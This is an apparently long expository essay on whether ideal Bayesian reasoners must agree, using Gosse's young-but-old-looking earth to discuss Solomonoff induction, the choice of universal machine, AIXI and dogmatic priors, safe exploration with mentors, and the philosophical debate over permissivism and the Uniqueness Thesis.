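No observation can separate Gosse's theory from an ordinary old earth, so a reasoner's view of the two depends on its prior. Most people feel that Gosse's theory is needlessly complicated, which would count against it under Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler explanations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to turn this advice into a prior covering every hypothesis a computer can express. If there were one correct prior of this kind, ideal reasoners would all start in the same place.

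### Measuring simplicity in bits

Compare two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One consists entirely of 9s, and "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely. The other is a random jumble, and the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use these numbers to explain Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that bears the name of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer U print it:

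K(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

U has to be a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program.

To get from complexity to probability, suppose that a stream of 0s and 1s encodes everything the reasoner will ever observe, and that U prints this stream while running a program chosen by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Any particular program of n bits then has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff's prior probability that the stream will begin with x is the total for all the programs that would make it do so:

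M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p that makes U print x first

To avoid double counting, the sum includes only the part of each program that U must read to print x. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program contributes half as much, so the shortest programs make up most of the total.

The reasoner predicts by conditionalising. Once it has seen x, its probability that the next bit will be 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. An ideal reasoner must therefore rescale them so that they add up to 1.

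### A limit on mistakes

The main attraction of this prior is that it limits how often the reasoner can be wrong. Suppose that a program of K bits prints the true stream. The argument is short:

1. The prior gives the whole stream a probability of at least 2^(−K), because that program alone contributes that much.
2. The probability of a stream is also the product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to each bit just before seeing it. This product therefore never falls below 2^(−K).
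3. Call a prediction wrong if the reasoner gave the bit that came up a probability of one half or less. Every wrong prediction at least halves the product.
4. The product can't halve more than K times, so the reasoner makes at most K wrong predictions, however long the stream goes on.

If a 1,000-bit program produces everything the reasoner observes, the reasoner will only ever make at most 1,000 wrong predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter give a related bound of ln(1/w) on the total probability that the reasoner ever assigns to bits that don't come up, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this bound is about 693. A similar bound holds on average for streams that involve chance, if a computer could calculate the probabilities.

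But these bounds don't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The bound of ln(1/w) holds for any prior that gives the true hypothesis some probability, whether or not the prior favours short programs. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that Solomonoff's prior is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and that it isn't clear what Ockham's razor adds.

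A prior over programs has to favour short ones to some extent, because its probabilities can't add up to more than 1. At most ten programs can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more, so all sufficiently long programs must have tiny probabilities. But a prior could still favour million-bit programs over ten-bit ones, as long as the probabilities fell at some greater length. This argument is therefore no reason to prefer the simpler of two particular hypotheses, such as an old earth and a young earth that looks old.

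A reasoner who uses this prior also assumes that some program, perhaps with random input, could produce everything they will observe. Sterkenburg points out that this is a substantive assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. Someone who thinks that God acts in ways no algorithm could reproduce might well reject it.

### A hundred extra bits

Let O again be an old earth, and G Gosse's young earth that looks old. Suppose that the shortest description of the world takes n bits if O is true, and that "made to look old" adds 100 bits. The prior odds of O to G are then

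2^(−n) / 2^(−(n + 100)) = 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1

A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and a longer hypothesis can overcome a disadvantage of that size. Each observation that is twice as probable on the longer hypothesis makes up one bit, so a hundred independent observations of that kind would bring the odds to even, and more would favor the longer hypothesis. But G gives every observation the same probability as O does, so no observation can reduce its disadvantage. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a program that reproduces all the data has a posterior probability of about 2^(K − length), where K is the length of the shortest program that does so, which means that only its excess length counts against it.

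The 100 is an invented figure, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| Extra bits that G needs | Odds of O to G, before and after all evidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0 | even |
| −10 (G is shorter) | 1 to 1,024 |

The second row is roughly the number of bits G would need if it added only a date, since picking out one year from 4.6 billion takes about 32 bits. A round number could take fewer bits.

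Everything therefore depends on the assumption that G needs the longer description, and there is a good argument for it. The rocks in G have to match a history that never happened. A program for G could list the position of every isotope and fossil, which would take far more than 100 bits. It could also simulate the whole history that O describes and then add an instruction marking where real events begin. The second program is much shorter, but it contains a program for O plus the extra instruction.

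The extra bits are a penalty for the false past and have nothing to do with whether God exists. Someone who believes that God made an old earth and someone who believes that God made a young one that looks old both include God in their descriptions, but the second description still needs the extra bits, just as Gosse's does when compared with an atheist geologist's. Whether including God makes a description longer is a separate question. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that theism is a simple hypothesis.

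### Grue emeralds and gruesome computers

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle that challenges any appeal to simplicity. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

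Whether green seems simpler than grue depends on the language a speaker starts with. Suppose somebody grew up speaking a language with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if already observed and green if not. To explain "green" to this person, we would have to say "grue if already observed, and bleen if not", which would seem complicated to them, just as the definition of "grue" seems complicated to us.

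*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) applies the puzzle to computers. Two short lines of Python can print 0s forever. Printing ten 0s and then 1s forever takes a longer program, because it has to count the 0s. A reasoner who measures simplicity by the length of Python programs and has seen ten 0s will tend to expect another 0. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second sequence has the shorter program.

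It is easy to design one. An ordinary computer only needs an added part that reverses every bit it prints after the tenth. The two-line program then prints ten 0s followed by 1s, and printing only 0s takes the longer program. The machine is still universal, because a programmer can get the output they want by writing a program for the version with those later bits reversed. A reasoner that measures simplicity on this machine will tend to expect a 1 after ten 0s. A machine could also be designed on which worlds begin partway through their histories by default, and a program needs extra instructions to make the earlier part real. On that machine, G would be shorter than O.

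Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this a "philosophical nuisance", because a designer would have to build the string into the hardware. They propose restricting the choice to natural machines, and suggest that a machine counts as natural if a short program can imitate it on a reference machine that everyone accepts. But they concede that no such reference machine exists, and that picking the most natural one would be circular. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight.

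Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice, because someone has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averages that include every universal machine produce the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach often appeal to the invariance theorem. If a program of c bits lets one machine imitate another, then no string's complexity on the first machine can exceed its complexity on the second by more than c. But c can be large. If translation took 30 bits in either direction, changing machines could make O up to 30 bits longer and G up to 30 bits shorter, so G's disadvantage of 100 bits might shrink to 40. If each translation took 50 bits, about six characters of text, the theorem would no longer guarantee that G had any disadvantage. Programs that translate between real computer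 languages are far longer than that. Sterkenburg says that the difference between a particular sequence's complexities on two machines can be "literally anything" if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed.

Solomonoff's mathematics works equally well on Python and on the gruesome machine. The gruesome machine looks contrived, and it is reasonable to prefer Python, but that preference has to come from outside the mathematics.

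### Neth's dilemma

Another defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. If a program of c bits translates between two machines, the prior based on one assigns every finite string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the other assigns it. Once rescaled, all of Solomonoff's priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem each reasoner gives probability 1 to eventual agreement. The bound on mistakes also implies that if the shortest program for an endless run of 0s takes 200 bits on the gruesome machine, a reasoner who uses that machine will wrongly expect a 1 at most 200 times.

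Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that it gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after seeing any particular number of green ones. The main objection is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. To find the shortest program that prints a string, you would have to try all the shorter ones. Some would still be running after a million years, and no general method can tell you whether such a program will ever print the string. Defenders usually reply that a computer can approximate the prior, for example by stopping every program after a fixed time.

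Neth argues that these two defences don't work together. The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which works against any prior that a computer can calculate:

1. Calculate the reasoner's probability that the next bit will be 1.
2. If it is less than one half, make the next bit a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
3. Repeat this forever.

A computer can carry out these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the reasoner never gives the next bit a probability of more than one half, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, and different priors can exclude different ones.

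Suppose Dora is certain that the bits come from tosses of a fair coin. Her probability for a 1 is always one half, so Putnam's recipe produces an endless run of 0s. Eli gives 50% credence to an endless run of 0s and 50% to the fair coin. If the stream is all 0s, then after ten bits Eli is more than 99.9% sure that the next will be a 0, while Dora is still 50% sure. They will never agree, even about the next bit. By Nielsen and Stewart's law, Eli should give a 50% chance to complete agreement in the end and a 50% chance to the distance between them tending to its maximum.

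Sterkenburg points out that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit. This includes Dora's prior, though it doesn't look like much of an approximation. It is therefore also hard to know what to conclude from *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), since "computable approximations to Solomonoff induction" would describe any other programs that make predictions. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a particular learning method makes and when they are appropriate.

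Defenders of Solomonoff's approach therefore face a dilemma. Relying on convergence requires priors that no computer can calculate, but if they rely on approximations instead, the choice between a natural machine and a gruesome one may matter forever. They could accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, but then all of these would exclude some of the same computable patterns in advance, which a universal prior was meant to avoid.

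One possible way out is that a reasoner's real credences follow the uncomputable prior, and the approximations are only tools for estimating them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such credences. That doubt matters for people and computers but not for ideal reasoners as such, because a reasoner that sees every logical consequence already does things that no computer can. An ideal reasoner could use Solomonoff's prior, but it would still have to choose a machine, and the definition of an ideal reasoner doesn't determine which one.

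### When computable reasoners do agree

Computable reasoners can't count on agreeing in general, but some pairs can. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026, first released in 2025) work out which streams lead to agreement between reasoners whose priors are close enough. Their result concerns weak merging, which requires two reasoners to agree in the long run about the next observation, but not about the whole future.

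The result depends on a precise definition of when a stream looks typical to a reasoner. A stream fails a test of typicality if an algorithm can place it in a series of sets to which the reasoner's prior gives probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An endless run of 0s fails by Dora's prior, which gives "the first bit is 0" a probability of 1/2, "the first two bits are 0" a probability of 1/4, and so on. Streams that pass every such test are Martin-Löf random relative to the prior.

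Let p be the first reasoner's probability that the next bit will be 1, and let q be the second reasoner's. Huttegger and colleagues measure the gap between the two forecasts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the forecasts are the same and positive when they differ. For priors that give every finite string a positive probability, their theorem is:

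A stream is Martin-Löf random relative to the first reasoner's computable prior if and only if the values of D along the stream have a finite sum for every computable prior close enough to the first reasoner's.

An endless series of positive numbers can have a finite total only if the numbers shrink towards zero, so the forecasts must converge. Two priors are "close enough" if the first reasoner's expected value for the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the data never exceeds a fixed limit, however much data there is. A variant of the theorem, which also requires that a computer can calculate that limit, matches a slightly weaker kind of randomness named after Claus-Peter Schnorr.

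One prior can be close to another in this sense without the reverse being true. Dora's probability for any finite string is never more than twice Eli's, so the logarithm of the ratio of hers to his never exceeds ln 2. Her prior is therefore close enough to his that their forecasts will converge on every stream that is random by her standards. But Eli gives 50% credence to an endless run of 0s, and on that stream the ratio of his probability to hers roughly doubles with every bit, so his prior is not close enough to hers for the theorem to guarantee him agreement.

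The theorem restores part of what Neth's argument put in doubt. Two reasoners that real computers could implement are guaranteed to agree about the next observation if they share enough assumptions and the stream of observations looks typical by the first reasoner's standards. Huttegger and colleagues don't claim to have found a universal prior, and they stress that the closeness conditions are substantive, so the result doesn't help reasoners who start too far apart.

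### The same fossils, different pasts

All of these results are about predicting the stream, and O and G predict the same stream. A reasoner who wants only to forecast the next fossil can add up the weights of all the programs that fit the data without asking which hypothesis is true.

It may be unclear which hypothesis a program belongs to. Consider a program that computes 4.6 billion years of history and prints only what human beings observe. We could take it to describe a world in which all those years happened, or Gosse's world, where most of them passed only in the mind of God. The output would be the same. To count 100 extra bits against G, a reasoner has to measure descriptions of the whole world, including the parts nobody observes, and treat the length of those descriptions as a guide to what is real. A reasoner can predict well with Solomonoff's prior without doing this.

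In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) disagree about whether there is a physical world outside our experience, and their dispute has the same structure as the one about the age of the earth. One of them is a realist. The other defends "algorithmic idealism", on which each of us is fundamentally a pattern of information, and Solomonoff's prior gives the chances of which pattern comes next. This theory doesn't assume an external world, but it implies that our experiences can come to follow the same probabilities as if we lived in a world with simple laws, and that simpler worlds are likelier to appear in this way. The idealist therefore expects the same sunrises and laboratory results as the realist. Their predictions differ only in exotic cases, such as what you should expect to experience if someone makes many simulated copies of you, and other people couldn't check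 those predictions. McQueen and Müller chose a method of debate designed for disputes that experiments can't easily resolve.

Suppose two ideal reasoners use Solomonoff's approach to weigh whole worlds, but choose different machines. G is 100 bits longer than O on the first reasoner's machine and 100 bits shorter on the second's. The reasoners will come to make the same predictions. But if O and G are the only hypotheses left, the first will have a credence of about one in 10³⁰ that the earth is young, and the second will have the same credence that it is old.

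## What if the reasoner decides which evidence it will see?

Anna and Ben could agree about the bent coin because they kept seeing new tosses whatever they did. But a lot of evidence is available only to people who look for it. For example, someone who never breaks open a rock can't measure the isotopes inside.

Doob's theorem covers only hypotheses that the whole stream of observations would settle. If a reasoner's actions shape that stream, they also affect which hypotheses the stream settles. The theorem still holds, but it gives no guarantee about experiments the reasoner never performs, and a reasoner can have good reasons not to perform one.

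*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example, which we can picture as two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The doubtful button gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the doubtful button always gives 0, and 0.25 that it gives 1 from the start. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1.

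Always pressing the safe button is worth 0.5. Trying the doubtful button once at the start, then sticking with it only if it pays, is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should experiment. But suppose it tries the doubtful button at step 100 and gets nothing. Its credence that the button never pays is now 102/103, or about 99%, and one more trial is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455

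That is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the safe button permanently. If the doubtful button starts paying at step 101, the agent will never find out, and it will stay about 99% confident of something false even though it has made no mistake.

### AIXI

The standard model of an ideal reasoner that also acts is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At every step AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, called environments, are rules that fix the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far. It begins with a universal prior over these environments and conditionalises on what it observes. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer could run AIXI, for much the same reason that none can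 calculate Solomonoff's prior.

AIXI plans ahead, so the value it assigns to an action already includes the use it could make of whatever it learns. It has no separate rule for when to experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores when it expects this to be useful and stops once it is sure enough about its environment. The paper also states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in any particular environment, including the real one.

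### The dogmatic prior

A reasoner who only makes predictions can recover from an odd choice of universal machine after a limited number of mistakes, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI may never recover. Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. It works for any policy (a rule that prescribes an action for every situation) that a computer could follow, and it needs a small positive number ε, which we can set at 0.01.

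1. Take an ordinary universal prior.
2. Define a forbidding environment, F. As long as the agent follows the policy, F gives every observation and reward the same probability as the ordinary prior does. Once the agent departs from the policy, F gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
3. Mix the two, giving F 100 times as much weight as the ordinary prior. F then has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99, and the ordinary prior has ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099.
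4. The mixture is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps about a hundredth of its former weight, and a hundredth of a positive number is positive.
5. While the agent follows the policy, F and the ordinary prior make everything it sees equally probable. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so F keeps its weight of 0.99 forever.
6. Departing from the policy is worth 0 if F is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.
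7. So the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Leike and Hutter call the policy a "dogmatic ideology", and their proof works whatever the policy's content. Suppose it forbids breaking open rocks, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from obeying it. Because 0.3 is greater than 0.0099, the agent leaves the rocks alone. If the rocks hold the only evidence about the age of the earth, an agent that starts out believing in a young earth will keep believing in it, even if it holds the plain version of the doctrine, which a single rock could discredit. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. In both, the prospect of an endless loss determines the choice without any evidence that the threat is real, although this agent thinks the threat is 99% likely.

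The agent may do very badly by following the policy. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, although it could get 1/2 by guessing at random.

It takes only a slight change of machine to do this. Leike and Hutter calculate that when ε is 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. For a reasoner that only predicts, seven extra bits raise the limit on wrong predictions by seven. For AIXI, they can determine its behaviour for as long as obeying brings enough reward. The invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of machine matters for Solomonoff's prior, therefore has no counterpart here.

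### How stubborn is this agent?

When ε is 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the dogmatic agent follows the policy only while it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. Below that, the agent might deviate, because it has almost nothing to lose by trying something else. Lowering ε to 0.0001 extends the guarantee to any expected reward above 0.0001.

The agent that avoids rocks also makes good predictions about everything it encounters. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a Bayesian agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth while it follows that policy. The agent will learn about the weather, the price of oranges and the rewards of obedience. It can be permanently wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

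The agent would give up its belief in F if the evidence contradicted it. Suppose it breaks open a rock by accident and then receives a reward of 0.2. F assigned that reward a probability of zero, so the agent's credence in F falls from 0.99 to zero in one step. Kurt Wise, by contrast, would keep his creationism whatever the evidence. The agent also differs from a believer in Gosse's theory, which no rock could test, because it could test F at any time but expects to lose too much reward by doing so.

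Finally, this prior was specially designed. On a machine without the doctrine built in, a world that punishes departures from one particular policy and a world that rewards them both need long descriptions of about the same length. An ordinary prior should therefore give both worlds tiny and similar weights. Leike and Hutter say that the machine behind the dogmatic prior should count as unnatural, but they have no general test for naturalness, so the difficulty is the same as with the gruesome machine. The theorem shows that giving every hypothesis some weight is not enough to prevent dogmatism, but it gives no reason to expect dogmatism from an ideal agent.

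### Making the agent experiment

The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment more often than its expected rewards justify, most simply by having it act at random now and then. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that directly estimates how much reward each action will bring and usually takes the best, but chooses at random at a small fixed rate. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided that its prior includes the truth about its own future rewards. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 10% per step, their theorem requires the rate of random choices to be at most one in 1,000 steps. AIXI can't match this result, because no deterministic agent is guaranteed to come within any margin smaller than 1/4 in every computable environment.

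"Best possible" here means the best the agent can do from its current situation. An agent that chooses at random between two actions once every 1,000 steps will break a taboo against one of them about once every 2,000 steps. If the threat was real, the agent will earn 0 forever after the first violation. Every action is then equally bad, so the agent meets the standard whatever it does.

An agent could also choose its experiments for what they would teach it. Laurent Orseau designed knowledge-seeking agents, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as exploring out of a desire for surprise. Surprise alone is a poor guide, because random noise is always surprising, and Leike reports that agents of this kind get distracted by it. A better version seeks information about which environment it is in:

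expected information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty afterwards

Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. If breaking open one rock would settle whether F is true, the expected gain is the whole of the agent's present uncertainty about F:

−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.0099 × log₂ 0.0099 = about 0.08 bits

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, maximises reward like AIXI until the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, and then it explores. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Once it drops below 0.08 bits, the agent will break open a rock even if it is 99% sure that doing so means it will never earn reward again. Leike and Hutter concede that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

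Curiosity may not be an efficient way to earn rewards. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies agents that act partly to reduce their uncertainty. When an agent has tried an action N times, the amount by which it may be underestimating the action's reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the information it would gain from another trial shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 100 trials, the possible error is a tenth of its original size but the information is only a hundredth, so a curious agent can stop exploring too soon. Its designer can correct for this, but curiosity still has no advantage over counting trials if the rewards stay fixed. It helps if they change, because knowledge that was useless for one goal may be useful for another.

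### When one trial could be fatal

Experiments are much safer if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike considers Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current credences, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. The agent with the dogmatic prior would ignore the threat of hell on about one pick in a hundred. Leike proves that if the environment allows recovery and the agent's discounting meets some conditions, the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero.

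Cohen and colleagues show that thorough exploration is disastrous for an agent that can't recover from its mistakes. They consider agents that are certain to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, and they assume that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Such an agent must keep retrying every action, because however often it has tried one, there is a computable environment in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever. If an action carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can escape only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

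Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable, and they compare it to a childhood decision one of them made. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the matter. He was surely right not to jump, and AIXI's caution looks reasonable for the same reason. Whether an agent that refuses to test its beliefs is dogmatic or prudent depends on whether its prior was sensible.

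A designer could instead control the agent's actions during an initial learning phase and make it break the taboo. One unpunished departure would refute F. But a different dogmatic prior could favour an environment that punishes departures only after the learning phase ends, and no amount of training would count against that. The designer also has to know which experiments are safe, so this method relies on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

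Other proposals let the agent consult somebody who has that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves its exploring to a mentor and calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs help. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) asks for help whenever a situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that its average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent must be able to judge how similar two situations are, and what it learns in one must carry over to others like it.

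These guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, and the mentor may share the agent's taboos. If the mentor has never broken open a rock either, the agent can match the mentor's performance and stop asking questions without ever learning how old the earth is.

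## Can two ideal reasoners rationally disagree on the same evidence?

Suppose two ideal reasoners have examined every rock and have the same evidence. One is 91% confident that the earth is old. The other is 91% confident that it is young and that God made it look old, as in Gosse's theory. They disagree only because they started with different priors. Both priors obey the laws of probability, but that does not settle whether both reasoners are rational.

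In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman gave the name "Uniqueness Thesis" to the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspending judgment. Applied to credences, the thesis says that a body of evidence justifies at most one credence in a claim. Permissivists deny uniqueness, which commits them only to the view that some evidence allows more than one rational attitude. They can therefore accept that nobody should doubt what their evidence entails. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that a single genuine example would refute uniqueness. In *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, Ross (2021) argues that four of five proposed counterexamples fail and that a slight change to the thesis accommodates the fifth.

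Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, reject uniqueness even for ideal reasoners. They think that, outside deductive logic, evidence often supports a claim only relative to a method of reasoning, and that several methods are rational. For a Bayesian, the method is a prior, and evidence E supports H for a reasoner if P(H | E) is greater than P(H) on that reasoner's prior. Some people reject uniqueness because nobody can work out the right credence to the last decimal place, but this reason doesn't apply to ideal reasoners, who have no need to approximate.

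Titelbaum and Kopec use "objective Bayesian" for someone who thinks exactly one prior is rational, and "subjective Bayesian" for someone who thinks more than one is. Subjective Bayesians in this sense can range from those who allow only a few similar priors to those who allow every coherent prior, however bizarre.

### One reasoner or two?

Permissivism could mean that one person may rationally hold either of two attitudes to a claim, or only that two people may rationally hold different ones. An ideal reasoner's prior and evidence determine its posterior, so it never has two credences to choose between. But another ideal reasoner with the same evidence might rationally have a different credence.

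Roger White, the best-known critic of permissivism, objects that if the evidence allowed both belief and disbelief, people could switch between them at will, each time concluding with relief that their latest opinion was true. Jackson and LaFore (2024), in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, answer that this follows only if nothing settles which attitude a person should have. The evidence may leave this open on its own but settle it when combined with the person's standards for weighing evidence. Permissivists can't give this answer if they also think that only evidence bears on what a person ought to believe. Jackson and LaFore suggest that such permissivists could call switching impractical rather than irrational, like alternating between two spoons while eating cereal.

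### White's pills

White's main argument, published in 2005, also applies when each person has only one rational option. Suppose the evidence makes it rational to believe that the earth is old and equally rational to believe that it is young. You could reach a conclusion by studying the evidence, or you could pick one of two pills at random, knowing that one produces belief in an old earth and the other belief in a young one. Either way, you would end up with a belief that the evidence permits, so studying the evidence seems to give you no better chance of being right than taking a pill. White finds this absurd and concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

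Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that reasoners don't regard all permissible standards as equally likely to lead to the truth. Part of having a standard is trusting it. The reasoner who is 91% confident in an old earth gives its own opinion a 91% chance of being right, but a random pill only

0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.5

A pill that changed the reasoner's standards as well as its belief would be no more attractive, because the reasoner would judge the new standards by its present ones. The reasoner who favours Gosse's theory can do the same calculation with the hypotheses swapped, so it also has good reason to refuse the pill.

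That explains why neither reasoner would take a pill, but an outsider can still see that one of them is wrong. White expects opinion to split about evenly when the evidence permits both beliefs, so only about half of careful reasoners would reach the truth. Titelbaum and Kopec think this is a mistake about probability. A bin with both red and green jellybeans might hold 95 red ones and 5 green ones, so a random bean doesn't necessarily have an even chance of being red. Similarly, if 95 out of 100 permissible methods lead to the truth about some question, someone who acquired one of them by an accident of upbringing has a 95% chance of being right. They mention that the research groups working with the UN's climate panel use different methods and often make different predictions, though the methods are reliable as far as anyone can tell.

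They also point out that luck affects which evidence people have, and that White doesn't object to this. He once learned that David Hume was born in 1711 by opening a random book at a random page, and he saw nothing wrong with believing it. If most evidence points towards the truth, getting it by luck does little harm, and the same is true of methods.

This is a good defence of permissivism about everyday questions, where people can find out which methods work. It doesn't help much with Gosse's theory, since no observation could show which of the two reasoners was right. On this question, White is right that examining the evidence brings a reasoner no closer to the truth.

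### Lefty and Righty

Feldman's argument began in a class on religion. Most of the students, who included theists and atheists, thought that reasonable people could disagree about God. Feldman wondered how they could think so after hearing one another's arguments. Suppose a detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and knows that only one of them is guilty. Evidence against one suspect is then evidence that the other is innocent, so the only reasonable thing to do is suspend judgment.

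Two detectives might weigh the evidence differently, with one more impressed that Lefty embezzled money and the other that Righty is suspected of having an affair. Feldman says that they then need reasons for their weightings. If they have reasons, they can discuss them and find out whose are better. Otherwise, they should admit that they have none and suspend judgment. Feldman says the same about scientific and religious worldviews, where people who know that there are other starting points need a reason to prefer their own.

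Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and the philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks it obvious that most of them could be reasonable even though they have seen the same evidence. Alvin Goldman points out that two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence, because they have led different lives. Schoenfield doubts that this explains much. If every small difference in experience counted, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio than a palaeontologist might have relevant evidence about dinosaurs that the palaeontologist lacked. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) argues against Feldman that completely sharing evidence is unrealistic in religious disputes, because people with different starting points will also disagree about what the evidence is. Whether real people can share all their evidence doesn't affect the case of the two ideal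 reasoners, who do so by stipulation.

But part of Feldman's case doesn't apply to them either. Feldman imagines two people looking out of a window, one of whom seems to see the dean standing outside while the other sees nobody. Both should suspend judgment, because one of them has made a mistake and they can't tell which. Ideal reasoners don't make such mistakes. When one learns that the other has reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, it learns something about the other's prior but nothing about the rocks.

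They can't easily suspend judgment, either. If suspending judgment means giving each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, it requires a prior that treats an old earth and Gosse's theory as equally probable, which is just another starting point. The result also depends on how many hypotheses the reasoner considers. If they added the hypothesis that the world was created five minutes ago and treated all three equally, each would get a credence of 1/3, and the reasoner would be two-thirds confident that the earth is young.

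Feldman's demand for a reason still applies. Titelbaum and Kopec offer two replies. A reasoner may not need a reason for its standards, because they are the point of view from which it judges reasons. Or it may have a reason that isn't evidence, such as the goals of its inquiry. Insisting that the reason must be evidence comes close to assuming uniqueness. Schoenfield adds that defenders of uniqueness are no better off, since they can't justify their own standards without relying on them. Even Earl Conee, who with Feldman developed the view that justification depends entirely on evidence, rejects Feldman's conclusion. *Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) argues that people who share everything relevant may still rationally believe that they differ in what they have to go on, and that this can justify different attitudes.

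### Wanting truth and fearing error

Another argument for permissivism starts from William James's observation that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals. Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but miss every truth. Thomas Kelly suggested in 2014 that reasonable people may balance the two goals differently and so respond differently to the same evidence.

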